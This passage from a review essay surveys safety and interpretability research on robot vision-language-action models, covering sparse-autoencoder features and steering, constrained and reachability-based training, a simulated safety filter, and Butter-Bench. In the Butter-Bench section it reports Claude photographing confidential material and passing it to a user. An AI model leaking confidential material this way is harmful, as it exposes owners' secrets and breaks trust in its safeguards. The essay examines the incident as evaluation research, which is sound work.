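Both methods look for concepts that the researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. The activity of a network layer is a list of thousands of numbers, nearly all of them non-zero, and a single number may play a part in many concepts. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features", each with its own direction $v_j$:

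$$x\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,v_j,\qquad \text{with most } f_j(x)=0$$

The SAE's encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder adds the active directions together to rebuild the original list. Training makes the rebuilt list as accurate as possible while keeping most features at zero. Researchers then look at when each feature becomes active and try to work out what it represents. A feature may not match a single human concept, so they also boost it and check whether the robot's behaviour changes as expected.

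Häon and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because training one takes a lot of data, while open robot datasets are limited and probably don't cover everything the original vision-language model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) nonetheless trained an SAE on each of four layers in π0.5's 18-layer language model. Each SAE had 2,048 features, of which 100 could be active at once.

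The team judged 95 of 120 sampled features to be interpretable. But many of these reflected particular memorised demonstrations, staying active through most of an episode and appearing in only a few similar scenes. General features became active briefly at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different episodes. The researchers labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest.

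| Model | Data for the SAEs | Tasks | General features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 428 simulated episodes | 10 | 42 of 9,389 (0.4%) |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 1,693 simulated episodes | 40 | 188 of 7,175 (2.6%) |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on DROID | 2,000 real episodes | 1,545 | 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) |

Some of the general features could steer a simulated robot. Boosting one that normally became active just before a grasp made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. Boosting another, linked to carrying, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Many other features that looked just as clear had weak or unpredictable effects.

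In the table, the share of general features rises with the number of tasks, which is consistent with the claim that small, narrow datasets limit SAEs. But the DROID version of π0.5 was itself trained on more varied data, so it may have memorised less, and the SAEs may have found more general features because the model had more of them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train several SAEs on the same model, using more or less varied data for each.

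Swann and colleagues also left most of the available data unused. They took 2,000 episodes from a dataset of about 75,000, citing limits on storage and computing. At four bytes per number, saving one layer's activity for every image piece in all 567,088 timesteps of their sample takes

$$567{,}088\times768\times2{,}048\times4\approx3.6\ \text{TB}$$

In its main experiments, the team averaged over the pieces, which reduces this to 4.6 GB. With the same averaging, one layer's activity for all of DROID would take about 174 GB. That fits on a laptop, but someone would still have to run π0.5 on every timestep to collect it.

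Averaging can discard information the robot needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs and tested the effect of replacing the original activity with an SAE's reconstruction. When they averaged over the 50 action positions in π0.5's action expert, the model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction closely matched the averages. That result doesn't invalidate the steering by Swann and colleagues, because they added a direction to the activity and left the rest in place.

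Grant and colleagues also found a way around the shortage of demonstrations. An SAE trains on a model's internal activity, and anyone with open weights and a simulator can generate more of it by running the model. Their project included over 420,000 runs. However, a simulator doesn't automatically supply variety, and an SAE won't find a feature for a toddler beside a stove if no scene contains one. The claim that data limits SAEs is therefore stronger for variety than for quantity.

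More data may not settle how useful SAEs are for steering. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that changing single features in π0.5's language model barely affected the policy's behaviour, while almost any change to its action expert made it fail. Swann and colleagues got clear effects from the same language model, but they picked a few promising features and boosted them, so the two results are compatible.

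The main experiment by Grant and colleagues bears more directly on safety. They recorded a VLA's internal activity during one task, then inserted it while the robot was given a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path from the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. If the activity had represented an idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene. The team repeated this on a real UR10e arm, with the block moved 10 to 15 cm after recording, and the arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs.

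They also found that four of the five VLAs relied less on the instruction than on the camera images whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. With a blank instruction, an improved version of OpenVLA still succeeded in 96% of attempts in one set of LIBERO tasks, against 99% with the correct instruction. Adding "and keep the cloth away from the stove" to an instruction may therefore have little effect on a robot that recognises a familiar chore.

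### Training and testing for safe movement

SafeVLA, from 2025, tries to make the policy itself safer. It comes from a team at Peking University that also works on aligning language models. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, describe its approach as constrained reinforcement learning. The policy practises a task, earning a reward $r_t$ for progress and a cost $c_t$ for unsafe events, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward within a safety budget $d$:

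$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later events less weight. In practice, the software subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts that multiple during training. Tayal and Nambi object that the budget limits only the average cost, so a policy can stay within it and still occasionally do something very dangerous. They add that the penalty can make a robot overcautious even when nothing is at risk.

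Their alternative borrows a tool from control engineering called reachability analysis. Suppose $\ell(s)$ measures how far a situation $s$ is from breaking a safety rule, with a negative value meaning that the robot has broken it. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the robot would reach if it behaved as safely as possible from then on:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

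A robot swinging a pan toward somebody may have a positive margin because it hasn't hit them yet, but a negative value because it can no longer stop in time. ShieldVLA trains a second network, a safety critic, to estimate this value. Training optimizes only for the task where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only for getting back to safety everywhere else. The finished policy runs without the critic.

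Labelling every camera frame by hand would be very expensive, so Tayal and Nambi recorded only whether anything unsafe had happened in each episode. An open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rated individual frames on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was moving toward it. In five test environments, ShieldVLA reduced total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

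These questions mostly concern action safety. A researcher could add one about whether a cloth is near a lit burner, but the training would be only as good as the vision-language model's ability to tell that the burner is hot.

Testing has a similar emphasis. SafeVLA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, measures the gap between how often a VLA succeeds and how often it does so safely. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) adopts its thresholds. An episode is unsafe if the robot moves an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 mm, applies more than 200 newtons of force, hits itself, or tilts something it is carrying by more than 15 degrees (30 in the longer tasks). π0.5 completed 88% of a set of long LIBERO tasks, but only 70.5% of its episodes were safe by this standard.

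Bolla asked what a world model would need to do to prevent these violations. Because a VLA starts from random noise, it can propose several different movements for the same situation. A safety filter could predict the result of each and pick the safest. To find out how well this could work, Bolla used the simulator itself as a perfect world model:

1. The filter saves the exact state of the simulated scene and tries out the movement that the VLA would normally make.
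2. If nothing goes wrong, the robot makes that movement.
3. Otherwise, the filter tries 15 alternatives and picks the one with the fewest violations.
4. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries two simple escape movements, such as lifting the arm.

The filter raised the share of safe episodes in the long tasks from 70.5% to 94%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. Learned models did much worse. Bolla trained several networks to predict violations and scored them by how often they rated an unsafe case as more dangerous than a safe one, where guessing would score 50%. Across different situations, the best network scored 86%, but so did one that was not given the proposed movement. When comparing 16 possible movements in the same situation, the networks scored only 55% to 56%. They had learned to recognise dangerous situations but could barely tell which movements were more dangerous.

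Even with the perfect simulator, the filter needed very accurate object positions. When Bolla shifted them by a median of about 3 mm, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain in one set of tasks and 34% in another. The filter was also too slow for a real robot, because it took 5 to 8 seconds to compare alternatives and the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

Bolla, an independent researcher, used open models and simulators and wrote the code with help from AI coding assistants. The project shows that one person without a lab can do useful safety research on VLAs. Someone with a physical robot arm will still have to test whether any camera system can locate objects precisely enough for such a filter to work.

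### A language model in charge of a simple robot

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, avoided expensive hardware in a different way, by using a robot vacuum. Their *Butter-Bench* evaluates the language model that plans a robot's actions separately from any VLA that carries them out. The vacuum was enough because the tasks required moving around and dealing with people rather than skilled handling. The best language models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with multi-step spatial planning and with understanding what people expected of them. Models with extra training in reasoning about the physical world did no better.

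Those scores date from October 2025, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably do better. Safety researchers have been most interested in the result in which Claude photographed confidential material and passed it to a user. In their white paper, Häon and Stocking treat this as a sign that Claude's training against revealing secrets is shallow, but Claude may not have recognised what was in the picture. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the model to describe the photograph before sending it, then repeat the test with the same text typed into a chat. If the model could read the document and sent the picture anyway, that would be much stronger evidence of a safeguard failing on a robot.

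This distinction also affects what a developer should fix. Better cameras might help if the model can't read the document, but if it can, it needs better training or a check on outgoing images.

### Who did this work, and with what

The table lists the main studies by the resources they used. The last column is a judgement based on the authors' affiliations and other work.

| Study | Models | Simulator or robot | Data | Authors' field |
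|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | LIBERO, UR5 arm | 195 new episodes | Robotics, with some alignment training |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | OpenVLA and three π models | LIBERO, DROID arm | Open datasets, labelled test runs | Robotics |
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5, OpenVLA | LIBERO, later a DROID arm | LIBERO, part of DROID | Robotics |
| Grant and colleagues | Five VLAs and a simpler policy | Four simulated benchmarks, UR10e arm | Their own test runs | Robotics and machine learning |
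| SafeVLA | SPOC-VLA | Simulated homes | Practice in simulation | Alignment |
| Tayal and Nambi | OmniVLA, SPOC-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT | Five environments, including a TurtleBot and a Franka arm | Practice runs scored by an open model | Control and machine learning |
| Bolla | π0.5, π0-FAST, SmolVLA | LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus, RoboCasa | Simulated runs | Independent |
| Sharrock and colleagues | General-purpose language models | Robot vacuum | None needed for training | Language-model testing |

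Every VLA in the table has open weights. At least five of the eight projects used a physical robot. The four interpretability projects used full-sized arms of a kind that university labs often own. None of the eight appears to have used an SO-101 or a YAM station, so cheap arms have made little visible difference to this kind of research so far.

Researchers often began their work without a physical robot and tested on one later. Swann and colleagues published the first version of their paper in March 2026 without any hardware tests. Grant and colleagues credit them with later using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to steer which object a real robot arm chose. The lack of a robot would have delayed that test, but it didn't prevent the team from finding the features.

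Roboticists were best placed to do this work because they could move from simulation to a nearby robot arm. Only SafeVLA and Butter-Bench came clearly from people who work mainly on language models or alignment. Häon is a partial exception among the roboticists, having held an AI safety fellowship at Cambridge in 2023 and credited it with an early introduction to interpretability. The white paper's argument that fellowships bring people into the field is consistent with its author's career, although one career is weak evidence.

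The eight studies were chosen for their relevance to alignment and may not be typical of the field. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, an April 2026 survey by Li, Yin and colleagues, divides the field mainly into attacks, defences, evaluation and deployment. Many of the papers it covers study ways to make VLAs misbehave, through tampered training data or misleading inputs, and ways to defend against them. It has no separate chapter on interpretability. The eight studies therefore overrepresent interpretability and underrepresent security.

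The survey describes a literature scattered across robot learning, adversarial machine learning, AI alignment and autonomous systems, with little exchange between these fields. Alignment researchers evidently contribute to this literature, but the list of fields doesn't show how many do. A proper count would require classifying each surveyed paper's authors by their earlier publications.

### Falling barriers and rising output

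Research on the internals of VLAs has grown quickly. Buurmeijer and colleagues credit Lu and colleagues with reading spatial relationships between objects from OpenVLA's internal activity in 2025. More recent papers have built on the studies from early 2026:

- *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses the measures that Swann and colleagues devised for general and memorised features, to compare VLAs with world action models.
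- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traces how π0.5 and a version of GR00T respond when someone changes the wording of an instruction.
- *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends steering to groups of directions.
- *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses SAEs to detect when a policy is failing.

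These papers and the ones they cite include at least five studies of VLA internals from 2025 and at least nine from 2026. The next table shows some of this work alongside the dates when models, data and cheap robots became easier to get.

| Period | What became easier to get | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DROID data, OpenVLA weights | None of the studies above |
| January to June 2025 | π0 weights | SafeVLA, work by Lu and colleagues |
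| July to December 2025 | Over 16,000 hobbyist datasets, mostly from SO-100 and SO-101 arms | Häon and colleagues, Sharrock and colleagues |
| January to June 2026 | MolmoAct 2 weights, code and data | Buurmeijer and colleagues, Swann and colleagues, Grant and colleagues, SafeVLA-Bench, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, *Beyond Task Success* |
| July to early December 2026 | Physical Intelligence's API, 100,000 hours of Human-1M | Bolla, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures* |

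The idea that open models made this research possible fits the dates and the survey's claim that the spread of open VLAs has shifted attention toward safety. How researchers used the models is stronger evidence. Nobody can record the activity inside π0.5 without its weights, so the interpretability work almost certainly depended on access to them.

The evidence for the other barriers is weaker. LIBERO and DROID appear repeatedly in these studies, but the largest new datasets rarely do, perhaps because they came out too recently. Hobby arms have been available for longer, so if price had been the main obstacle, alignment researchers without a lab should by now be publishing experiments on them. None of the studies above fits that description.

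The pattern fits a shortage of researchers better than a shortage of robots. Open weights led to more safety research, but most of it came from groups that already worked on robots. Alignment researchers could have done much of this work with a simulator and a rented GPU. The studies can't show whether those researchers lacked mentors or thought robots were unimportant, since either reason would have kept them away. Butter-Bench also fits the view that people who test language models will add robots to their existing work.

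Timing alone can't establish any of this, because many other things changed in the same two years. Companies put billions of dollars into robot foundation models, which would have produced more papers of every kind. Interpretability studies in the count rose from five to nine, but if the total number of VLA papers doubled over the same period, interpretability's share of the field shrank. Researchers had also spent several years developing SAEs on language models before anyone applied them to robots. And AI coding assistants, which Bolla used, make it easier for one person to take on a project that once needed a team.

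The effect of access is also hard to judge because a study can take a year from first experiment to publication. Work on MolmoAct 2 or a newly bought YAM station might not appear until 2027. Tracking individual researchers would be a more convincing test. If many researchers publishing their first VLA safety paper had previously published only on language models, and began their robot projects soon after a model or a cheap arm became available, that would be good evidence that lack of access had been holding them back.
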